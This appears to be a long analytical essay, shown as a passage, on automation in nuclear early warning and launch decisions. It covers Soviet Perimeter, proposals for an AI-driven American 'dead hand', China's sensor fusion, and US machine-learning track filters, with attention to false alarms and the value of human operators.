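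NHK corrected its false alert in five minutes, according to Toyo Keizai's *Japan issues false alarm about a missile launch*, or about ten, according to DW's *Japan public TV sends false missile alert* (2018). Both times are far shorter than Hawaii's. The correction was easier for NHK because a newsroom publishes new messages all day and needs no special code to do so. NHK's mistake was also the kind that Governor Ige had first described, in which someone sends a missile alert unintentionally, so a clearer screen might well have prevented it.

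### Starting an alarm and stopping one

Hawaii's two-person rule prevents an officer from starting an alarm alone. Every officer can still stop one, and the second officer can now also do so by refusing approval. Replacing both officers with software would remove their power to start or stop an alarm. The Hawaii alert is good evidence for the two-person rule but very little evidence for replacing the officers, because the people in the room who were not confused recognised and cancelled the false alert.

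A person's power to stop a warning is more useful if they have the information to tell whether it is mistaken. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii argued at the hearing that the federal government should issue missile alerts itself, because its military would be the first to know of a launch. Bypassing the state's officers would sacrifice little useful judgement, because they have no sensor data with which to challenge a mistaken warning from the military. Removing NORAD's operators would sacrifice much more, because they can check a warning against the satellites and radars.

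Requiring a second person could also delay a real alert if one officer is away from the desk or hesitates, and people in Hawaii would have only about fifteen minutes to find shelter. An officer with the power to cancel alerts could mistake a real attack for a drill and cancel a genuine warning, so it makes sense to check with Pacific Command before announcing that there is no missile. On 13 January that check was complete by 8:10, but the public waited another 35 minutes for the correction.

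## Plans to automate retaliation, and China's search for technical safeguards

Soviet engineers once designed a system that could have retaliated against a nuclear attack without a human order. The best evidence suggests that a fully automatic version never went into service, although popular accounts describe the system the Soviet Union did deploy, Perimeter (often called Dead Hand), as a real doomsday machine.

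### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could retaliate. To address this, Perimeter uses a command rocket that carries a radio transmitter. The rocket flies over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Pavel Podvig edited. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

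In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) used interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to reconstruct a test on 13 November 1984. A command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart, but saw nothing remarkable in them.

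A command post could send such an order without the country's leader only if three conditions held. The leader had to have already authorised this kind of retaliation, probably early in a crisis. The equipment had to confirm that it had lost contact with the leader. And detectors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

A blog post on Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town near Moscow. According to the post, they would go through these conditions as a checklist and could launch the command rockets if all three held. A blog is weak evidence, but its list closely matches the one in the 2001 chapter, and Blair also mentions a small team. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that it is unknown how much freedom the officers had to wait or refuse.

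### Was it ever fully automatic?

Part of the confusion comes from the word "automatic". Blair wrote that the apparatus was "totally automated" apart from the small team, and that missiles would fire without their local crews. But bypassing the silo crews automates only the delivery of an order, and a person in the bunker may still have to give it. Podvig made this objection to a similar article by Blair in the comments on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006).

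The most useful document is an internal Communist Party paper from 1985, which Podvig's post quotes. Oleg Belyakov, who wrote it, headed the Central Committee department that oversaw the arms industry. He complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have switched the system on during a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Someone in his position would hardly have complained that a system was being neglected if it was already running, so the 1984 test was probably of something less automatic. The paper can't show what happened after 1985.

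The testimony is contradictory. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes an interview with Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer. He said his team had designed sensors to launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or cut off, and that two senior officials had approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

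Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same researchers that Russia had a system that would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone, with "no need for anyone to push a button". His account, recorded in *Cold War Interviews*, the study's volume of testimony, is quite different from Surikov's, in which Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeyev to reject the automatic trigger.

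*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several other interviewees also thought the automatic trigger was deployed, for use only in a crisis. But General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored such systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped work on them. All these men recalled secret work years later, and the researchers wrote up the Surikov and Korobushin interviews from notes.

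Surikov and Danilevich seem more likely to be right, because the 1985 paper fits their account and because Surikov was admitting that his own design had failed. Podvig also concludes from Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among Soviet leaders and that the command system never operated in this mode.

The 2001 chapter gives the most specific reason for the rejection. Under the original plan, a leader who saw the first signs of an attack could start a countdown. The command rockets would then launch by themselves unless an order to stop arrived in time, which put a human on the loop. Soviet planners worried that nobody could stop the countdown once it began. This is a serious objection because a failed communications line would block the order to stop even if the warning had been false.

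Perimeter apparently still works. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a Russian news report that the system has been modernised. The report is based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces. It is unclear from the headline whether the modernisation changed anyone's role in the bunker.

### The case that it made war less likely

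Valery Yarynich, who wrote a book on Soviet nuclear command, argued that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, say that guaranteed retaliation would keep an overeager leader from launching too early. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

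This is a good argument, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that firing in response to a false alarm would cause 100 units of harm, and that waiting during a real attack would cause 25 units, because the leader might die before giving the order. Waiting is better as long as the chance that the attack is real, times 25, is smaller than the chance that the alarm is false, times 100. The two sides are equal when the chance of a real attack is 80%, so a leader who is 85% sure should fire. If Perimeter reduces the harm from waiting to 1 unit, the break-even point rises to about 99%, and the same leader should wait.

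Perimeter could have this effect even if the enemy knew nothing about it, because the leaders it is supposed to reassure already know it exists. Secrecy does make a doomsday machine useless for frightening an opponent, as a character points out in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

Experts disagree about how much reassurance Soviet leaders needed. Surikov said that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because people who knew the systems did not believe they could survive an attack and respond. Podvig thinks the plan was to absorb an attack first. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive, and that they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Surikov is right, Perimeter removed a dangerous temptation to strike first. That temptation was weaker if Podvig is right, though retaliating later still depended on getting the order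 through.

On either view, most of the benefit comes from command rockets and bunkers that survive an attack. Removing the last few officers adds only the assurance that no one will hesitate, and identifying a nuclear attack would then depend on sensors alone.

### What the sensors would have to get right

Detecting a nuclear explosion is easier than detecting an incoming attack. A system that waited for explosions would not have reacted to the satellites' false alarm of September 1983, since nothing exploded. In this respect, even an automatic Perimeter would have been safer than launch on warning.

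Its sensors could still be wrong. Korobushin's interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, and he replied that it was switched on only during a crisis. That makes an accident less likely in peacetime but doesn't rule out an earthquake setting it off during a crisis. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and overpressure (the blast wave) as the triggers, and said it would take a combination of them. An earthquake produces no radioactivity, so it would not set off a system that required all three. However, Burr and Savranskaya's summary gives the triggers as alternatives, and a system that needed only one would be far easier to set off by mistake.

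A single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow would be harder to handle. It would produce the light, the radiation and the blast, and it might also cut the lines to the leadership. If it did, and someone had already switched the system on, this one accident would meet both remaining conditions, making it a common-cause failure. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. A program would make the same allowance only if a programmer had included it.

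According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But this target would not cover a launch by a machine that correctly followed its instructions after a mistaken reading, because that launch would be authorised.

Officers in a bunker might catch such a mistake by asking why there had been only one explosion, or by checking whether ordinary radio stations were still on the air. They might also follow the procedure without questioning it. Nobody outside Russia knows what their orders allowed, so it is hard to say how much protection the officers gave. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, which is the only time anyone would switch the system on. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled three routes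 to accidental nuclear war, including a false indication of attack from Dead Hand.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019), both specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a more ambitious plan for the United States. They started from the premise that the time available for a decision is shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive and ballistic missiles take half an hour or less, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and can take roundabout routes, so radars might not detect them at all.

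Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options and saw drawbacks in all of them. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little time to react as it had and might agree to arms control.

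Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a fitting response from those the president had chosen in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They noted that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the software would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. It would therefore take over all four jobs, from detection to launch. Because it could act before anything had exploded, a false warning that would not have triggered Perimeter could trigger this system.

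During the November 1979 alert at NORAD, officers needed almost six minutes to reject a simulated attack that looked real. Lowther and McGiffin thought a president might have six minutes at most. Software could compare the warning with the sensor data much faster than the officers did, but a system built to fire within those six minutes would leave people no time to notice anything its programmers had missed.

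The proposal also solves only part of the problem. Software can shorten the time people spend deciding and sending orders, but it can't respond to a cruise missile that no sensor has detected. Dealing with that threat would take better sensors, or forces that can survive a first strike and so don't need to retaliate quickly.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged some of the difficulties. They wrote that a computer can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They called AI "no panacea" and said they cared more about getting people to face the problem of shrinking time than about which solution the country chose. But they renewed the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024).

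Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, reported the idea for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an enemy could feed such a system misleading data, and that making AI resistant to this has proved very hard.

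*Out of the Loop*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), gives a historical example of bad data distorting a warning program's results without enemy interference. A Soviet program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it mostly information that confirmed what they already believed about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to the Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983. Replacing an operator with software does not remove human bias if people with the same bias choose the data.

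American officials do not seem to have been tempted to let AI make nuclear decisions. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that in 2021 he suggested publicly promising not to do so. Defense Department staff found the suggestion odd and asked why anyone would give AI that role. McGuire wants AI throughout the warning system but thinks the first decision to use a nuclear weapon must stay with the president.

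### Are automated threats more convincing?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a country could also use it for blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would not take survival into account unless it was programmed to, so a leader who hands it the decision might be more convincing, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

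They tested this with survey experiments in Britain. Everyone first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In one form of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would fire automatically if Russia's early warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one form, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

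The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control:

| Sample | Belief that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to back down | Fear of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically clear difference | Higher |
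| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points higher | No clear difference |

Respondents in the first survey read an explicit statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which probably exaggerated the contrast. The other two surveys left that statement out. In the first survey, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated threat.

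The result for the MPs is the most relevant to policy. It is also the strangest, because they were more willing to back down from an automated threat but no more inclined to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it would be easier to justify retreat to voters. But nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is only ten or eleven people, and the difference on the seven-point scale was just 0.18. Making the nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect across all three surveys.

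The scenario also removed a real blackmailer's hardest problem, proving that the system is on, by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that no government would show an enemy its source code, and that governments have a reason to bluff if automated threats work. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to avoid automation, but they worry about leaders who fear being killed in a first strike or are losing a conventional war.

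Even a modest advantage could give such a leader a reason to remove the operator who might catch an error, or at least to claim to have done so. An operator who can cancel a mistaken launch makes the system safer, but could also cancel the launch that the leader has threatened, which makes the threat less convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the public's greater fear of accidents could even help the blackmailer.

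The trigger in their scenario would also be much more prone to error than Perimeter's. Nuclear explosions on national territory are much harder to misidentify than strike aircraft near Estonia, where military flights are common. In 2003 Patriot's computers misclassified a returning British jet as a missile, and a similar error in this scenario would launch a nuclear weapon.

Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate launches themselves. They recommend forces that can survive a first strike, because a government confident that it can retaliate has less reason to automate. They also recommend a treaty against automated launch, though they admit that checking compliance might be impossible.

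### China's early warning counterstrike

China seems to be taking a different approach, in which people still make the decision but use software to determine whether an attack is real. Its "early warning counterstrike" posture is essentially launch on warning. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the US Defense Department judged that China uses several large radars and infrared satellites to support this posture, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study by Richter and Tom (2026) for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

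China therefore has both kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology needs. Richter and Tom think it probably does not require the two to agree before it retaliates. They could not consult Chinese launch procedures, which are secret, so they worked from military textbooks, newspapers and technical journals:

| Judgement about China | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| It can detect missiles in time to fire before they land | US Defense Department assessment | Official American estimate |
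| It probably lacks a dual phenomenology rule | Research on merging sensor data; emphasis on speed; little discussion of such a rule | Inferred, and hard to hold with high confidence |
| It prefers technical remedies for false alarms to slower procedures | Many engineering studies, few proposals for political or regulatory safeguards | Inferred |
| It probably does not automate retaliation | Public warnings by Chinese experts; Xi Jinping's 2024 statement with President Biden on human control | Inferred from public statements |

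There is fairly strong evidence that China prioritizes speed. China's 2020 textbook on military strategy treats rapid response as essential and hardly mentions false alarms. In November 2025, a Chinese military university praised a research director for removing security measures that had slowed down command and control. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. This concern is understandable because China has only about 600 warheads, and a small force has more to lose from a surprise attack. It also suggests a lower threshold for raising the alarm.

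The technical remedies are sensible, but like the filters that Soviet engineers added after 1983, they cover only known causes of false alarms. One group of Chinese engineers proposed combining several radar scans around the point where a track should appear next, so that a single stray reading would not count. Researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

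Chinese researchers have used machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors into a single decision about whether an object is a ballistic missile. This reduces random noise, saves time and keeps the system working if one sensor fails. But a large error in one sensor can also override the readings from the others.

Suppose the software treats a satellite reading as 1,000 times more likely during a real launch than during a harmless event. The radar has detected nothing, which the software treats as half as likely during a real launch as during a harmless event, because the missile may still be below the horizon. If the software multiplies the two figures, the merged evidence still favours a launch by 500 to 1. Under dual phenomenology, the warning would remain unconfirmed because only the satellite has detected anything. Merging saves several minutes if the launch is real. But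 if the satellite has detected sunlight on clouds, the figure of 1,000 was wrong, and the merged result hides that only one sensor supports it.

Richter and Tom say that merging data does not prove the absence of a dual phenomenology rule. They would change their view if they found that the merged verdict was only advisory, that separate software assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more openly. They found few of these signs, but the lack of such signs is the weakest part of their case. Engineers publish papers about filters and algorithms, while a rule about who must confirm what before a nuclear launch would probably never appear in a journal.

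Their doubt that China automates retaliation also rests on public statements. In 2021 an expert writing in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to build automated retaliation systems. The article shows that Chinese officers know this history, but a government could publish such an article regardless of what it was building.

If Richter and Tom are right on both points, Chinese operators would still be in the loop but might see only a merged verdict. In 1979 and 1980, American officers compared warnings with separate satellite and radar reports. An operator who saw only a single high-confidence score could not do this, and would have little reason to doubt the score with minutes to decide. China could avoid much of this risk by showing the satellite and radar results separately beside the merged verdict.

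## Machine learning in American missile warning since 2024

The United States is also adding machine learning to missile warning, and it has published more about its plans than China has. Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, has developed software to filter out false tracks. A new ground system called FORGE already processes satellite data for crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data within five seconds. None of this software would order a launch, but it affects which tracks operators see and how long they have to look at each one. The software requested in September would also affect whether anyone needs to look at the tracks.

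### How the software sorts tracks

The Defense Support Program's heat-sensing satellites watched for missiles from the 1970s until the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, and they also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

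The company's solution is called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains the warning satellite systems, and her team won an internal Space Force competition with the idea in 2022. At the time, Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*.

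This kind of software learns from old tracks that people have marked as real or false. Northrop used the archives of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that followed the Defense Support Program. The software takes dozens of measurements of each track, including speed, shape and altitude. A ballistic missile climbs and accelerates while its motor burns, whereas a forest fire stays in place and a jet aircraft levels off. During training, the software adjusts the weight of each measurement until its classifications match the archive's labels as closely as possible. It can then assess a new track as the data arrive.

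Using more measurements can reduce false alarms and missed launches at the same time, because two events that look alike in one respect often differ in another. But the archive's labels presumably record what earlier crews and analysts decided. If they dismissed a real launch, the archive lists it as a false alarm, and the software learns to dismiss similar launches.

### Where the 80% comes from

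Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, the software cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event. Reim repeated the figure in a trade press article, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, but Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* puts the reduction at 70%. A 70% cut leaves 360 false tracks for each real launch, 50% more than the 240 left by an 80% cut. All these figures come from the company that makes the software or the Space Force team that proposed it, and neither seems to have published the study.

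A "real event" here is any missile launch, including tests and missiles that other countries fire at each other. None was an attack on the United States. The software therefore makes it more likely that a given track is a missile, but it does not show that a warning of attack is true.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. If there were 1,200 false alarms for every real event, 6,500 potential events a month would include only five or six launches. Yet by Hayes's figures, a crew at Buckley sees at least that many in one quiet shift. One guess is that the 1,200 includes tracks that existing software discards before anyone sees them, while the 6,500 includes only those that reach a person.

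The claim that the software discarded no real events is more important than the 80%, and its strength depends on how many real launches the test included. Sodders does not give the number. If the test had the usual 1,200 false tracks for each real one, then 100,000 tracks included about 83 launches. A filter that misses one launch in a hundred would have a 43% chance of getting through 83 launches without a miss. The table shows how high the true miss rate could plausibly be after a perfect score:

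| Real launches in the test | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The developers may well have added launches from the archive, which would make the result much more convincing. They could settle this by publishing the number of launches they used.

### Who looks at the rejected tracks?

Stengel said the software would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, and that he had "never heard of replacing the human". McCorvey wanted operators to see fewer false events, so that "all they have to do is make the final decision".

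Reducing the operator's workload conflicts with letting the operator catch real missiles that the software wrongly rejects. If every rejected track stays on the screen with a label, the operator can still catch such a missile but must review as many tracks as before, about nine an hour based on the published figures. If the software removes 80% of the false tracks, the operator has about two an hour to review and never sees the rest.

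A likely compromise is to show operators the doubtful tracks and hide those the software rates as almost certainly harmless. An operator would then approve every warning, but nobody would check the hidden tracks, so this kind of human review would protect against false alarms much better than against missed attacks.

The Space Force expected to accept the software by the end of March 2025. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced that it did, so as of early December 2026 it is unclear whether any crew uses the software. FORGE may have made the software obsolete, because Northrop designed it to work with the older ground system.

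### What FORGE does

FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) handles an earlier step, turning infrared data from satellites into the detections and tracks that operators see. The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the second delivery of FORGE on 23 September 2025. According to Space Operations Command, this delivery added new processing software to hardware that the squadron had accepted in April 2024.

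Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, lists four parts of FORGE: a common software framework, the processing programs, command and control, and the relay stations on the ground. It credits the new processing with faster detection and longer tracking. The framework was still unfinished in April 2025, when Space Systems Command announced a $259 million contract for SciTec, the developer of the processing programs, to enhance it.

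It is hard to tell how much of FORGE is machine learning. Neither command mentioned any when announcing the September delivery, but SciTec (2025) advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and credits the new processing with detecting "more and stealthier threats sooner". SciTec has a commercial reason to promote its use of AI, but it also wrote the code, so machine learning is probably already helping American crews detect missiles, a job machines have done for decades with little objection.

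Greater sensitivity should mean fewer missed launches. By Stengel's reasoning, it will also produce more false tracks unless the sorting improves too. Even if SciTec and Northrop are both right about their products, operators could still end up with as many false tracks as before.

### The request for an answer in five seconds

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, wants a much broader system. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, its notice inviting companies to bid, describes software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data, maps and classified intelligence reports. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and ideally within two. It should also explain its reasoning, attach a confidence score to each alert and record the sources it used.

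DIU wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In an automated workflow, other machines would act on the alerts with no analyst or supervisor watching. Experts disagree on what "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

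The same product would work for all these arrangements. Once it can send alerts directly to other machines, the military could probably remove the analyst by changing a setting. That would attract much less attention than buying a new system.

The notice does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project mainly as help for missile defence, where crews must quickly decide which incoming missiles to target with a limited supply of interceptors. Automation is easier to justify there than in nuclear warning. But the notice covers missile threats in general, and the same satellites serve both purposes. Patriot's automatic mode came from a nuclear system, and a mode suited to missile defence could be adopted for nuclear warning just as easily.

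DIU set a numerical target for speed but not for accuracy. Bidders must document their models and test data so that the government can evaluate them. Proven improvements in accuracy and experience of testing models against realistic cases count in a bidder's favour but are not required. The bidders' demonstration will take place in an unclassified test environment, so it is unlikely to include the most realistic warning data. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition.

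Bids closed on 24 September, and DIU does not appear to have announced a winner by early December. On 4 December it chose Anduril, Raft and Snowflake for Project Hydra, a separate effort to link the Space Force's ground systems (Lawrence, 2026, *DIU picks three companies for ‘Project Hydra,’ to connect Space Force ground*).

### What operators and leaders would gain

The most immediate gain would be less overload for warning officers, because each false track that software removes during a large attack leaves them more time for the real ones. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes Captain Olivia Lane, a missile warning officer who was on duty in Qatar in April 2024 when more than 150 missiles flew toward Israel within hours. In October 2024 she led a team that tracked nearly 200 more.

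However, a filter cannot reduce the number of real missiles. Crews also improve with practice. Lane's team cut its processing times by more than 38% in October, partly by applying what she had learned in April. A fair test would compare new software with a crew that has this kind of experience. But even an excellent crew has limits, and DIU expects data to arrive at up to 5 gigabytes a minute in a burst, about 200 times the normal rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute.

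Software also checks every track equally closely. Human operators can get bored, and staying alert is very difficult when, on the published ratio, an operator who dismissed every potential event without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

AI could also help detect faulty equipment earlier. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that it could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. In 1983, a program that also monitored the Soviet satellite's condition could have flagged its sensor as possibly faulty because it sent five similar reports while at an awkward angle to the sun. Agahi also proposes comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. American computers were already doing this in 1980, so the gain would be in speed and accuracy.

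Software could also compare different sources in seconds, a task that took NORAD's officers minutes in 1979. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

The time saved would be fairly small, however. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report about three minutes after the first detection, so instant analysis could save at most three minutes. It would not make the radars detect the missile sooner. Officers might also use the time saved to call the president earlier, when there is even less evidence to discuss.

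*Out of the Loop* was about automated threats, but *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also sets out the optimistic case for AI in early warning, which is that better analysis would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. SIPRI warns that greater reliance on AI could cause more of both. The optimists have the better argument when the task is telling missiles from harmless heat, because developers have plenty of real launches to learn from and can usually find out afterwards whether the software was right. They have neither advantage when the task is judging whether an attack is under way.

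### No attack to learn from

There is no training data for nuclear war, as AI Frontiers points out. This hardly matters for recognising a single missile, because a missile has the same motor in a test as in an attack. But developers have to rely on simulation for an attack in which hundreds of missiles launch at once while satellites are blinded and radar stations stop responding.

Better models can partly make up for the lack of data from real attacks. A general-purpose model trained on many texts about nuclear strategy can infer, without recordings of an attack, that a first strike would be unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Agahi doubts that AI systems understand the political and military context of a launch, but this objection is weaker against the software DIU wants, which would also process intelligence reports.

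However, testers can only try better models on simulated attacks. They can establish how the software performs in the simulations, but not how closely the simulations resemble a real attack. The same problem applies to operators, who have never seen a nuclear attack and also train on simulations. The lack of data is therefore a reason to distrust confident claims about either software or operators, and does not by itself favour keeping the operators.

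### New missiles, new satellites and unusual weather

Distribution shift is a more routine problem. Stengel said that whenever a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, developers have to add it to the training data. Until they do, a missile that flies lower or turns more sharply than its predecessors could look more like a harmless object. Rare weather could also make something harmless look like a launch, as sunlight on clouds probably did in 1983.

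The warning system is also changing. Northrop trained its filter on data from SBIRS, and new satellites will record the same missile differently. Contractors finished the first next-generation satellite in January 2026, and it will launch no earlier than October, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The programme dropped its plan for a full virtual copy of the satellite around 2021 to save money and time, but its simulations of the sensors could provide some early training data. In October 2025 SciTec promised four more major FORGE deliveries within two years, and each could alter the tracks that other software receives.

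Better models should solve much of this problem. They can generalise from fewer examples, and developers can retrain them as new data arrive. They can also flag a track that is unlike anything in the training data. However capable the model is, flagging helps only if developers design the system to send unfamiliar tracks to an operator instead of counting them as false.

No model, however good, can use information that it never receives, such as Norway's letter in 1995.

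### Deception

An enemy could try to make an attack look harmless, so that the software discards it, or make something harmless look like an attack. It could also try to tamper with the data in transit or with the training examples. SIPRI (2024) lists vulnerability to cyberattack among the factors that may slow the use of AI in nuclear systems.

People can be fooled too. Secrecy also helps the defender, because an enemy without the software cannot easily practise against it. But a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every copy, whereas operators vary, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Sides did in 1988.

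Better models will probably be harder to deceive, but the enemy will have better models too, and developers cannot train against a trick they have not thought of. Dual phenomenology offers more dependable protection because a trick would have to work on both kinds of sensor.

### What a confidence score measures

A confidence score is accurate if events with a score of 90% turn out to be real nine times in ten. Developers can check this for launches and correct the scores if they are too high. More data and better models can also make the scores more accurate. Developers also have to allow for how common launches are at the time, because scores that were accurate in a quiet month may be misleading during a war.

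Testers have no data to check the scores for attacks against. If software reports 99.9% confidence that an attack is under way, they would need about 3,000 such alerts from real conditions, all correct, to be reasonably sure that no more than one in a thousand is wrong. A better model might produce a more sensible score, but testers still could not verify it.

People could also misunderstand an accurate score. The software may report 99% confidence that a track is a missile, and an officer several steps up the chain of command may take this as 99% confidence in an attack. Showing separate scores for whether the object is a missile, where it is heading and whether it is part of an attack would make this mistake less likely. Leaving out any score that the developers cannot check would also help.

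### Launches that nobody sees

Officers hold conferences about false alarms, and engineers look for the cause. But when a filter discards a real launch, nobody finds out unless another sensor detects it, so crews could rely on the filter for years without learning what it misses.

Astronomers searching for radio signals from other civilisations have a similar problem, because they have far too many candidates to inspect by eye. Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, tested a machine learning filter for this search by adding artificial signals and interference to real telescope data. The filter caught 59% of faint signals like those it was trained on, but its detection rate fell to 9% as the same kind of signal became brighter. Brighter signals should be easier to detect, but these were presumably too unlike the training examples. The standard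 test on familiar data had not revealed the problem.

One researcher trained this small model, and a military system should do far better. The lesson for missile warning is that tests on ordinary launches cannot show whether the software would recognise a large attack, which would be more conspicuous than anything in the archive.

Better models will discard fewer real launches, but someone still has to look for those they do discard. Checking a random sample would not be enough. Based on the published figures, a filter that removes 80% of false tracks would discard about 5,200 tracks a month. If one of those each month were a real launch and analysts checked 1% of the discards, they would take more than eight years on average to find the first one.

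One analyst could check every discarded track in about three hours a day, at a minute per track, away from the pressure of the operations floor. The analyst would usually be too late to warn anyone about a missile the filter had discarded, but could discover what kind of launch it was missing before a more serious one occurred.

### When separate sensors share one program

DIU's software would combine sources that used to reach people separately. As in the Chinese research on merging sensor data, a large error in one source could override the others. Intelligence reports add another risk because they may not be independent of the sensors.

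Suppose a satellite reading is 20 times as likely if there has been a launch as if there has not. An intelligence report of a launch then arrives, and the software treats it as separate evidence of the same strength, so it calculates that the combined evidence favours a launch by 400 to 1. But if the person who wrote the report relied on the same satellite reading, the correct figure is still 20 to 1.

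A report that an enemy is preparing to attack could also change how the software interprets an ambiguous radar return, which would then seem to confirm the report. People make this mistake too, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done when they expected an F-14. But software that merges data from several sources can misread all of them this way at once and present the result as agreement among them.

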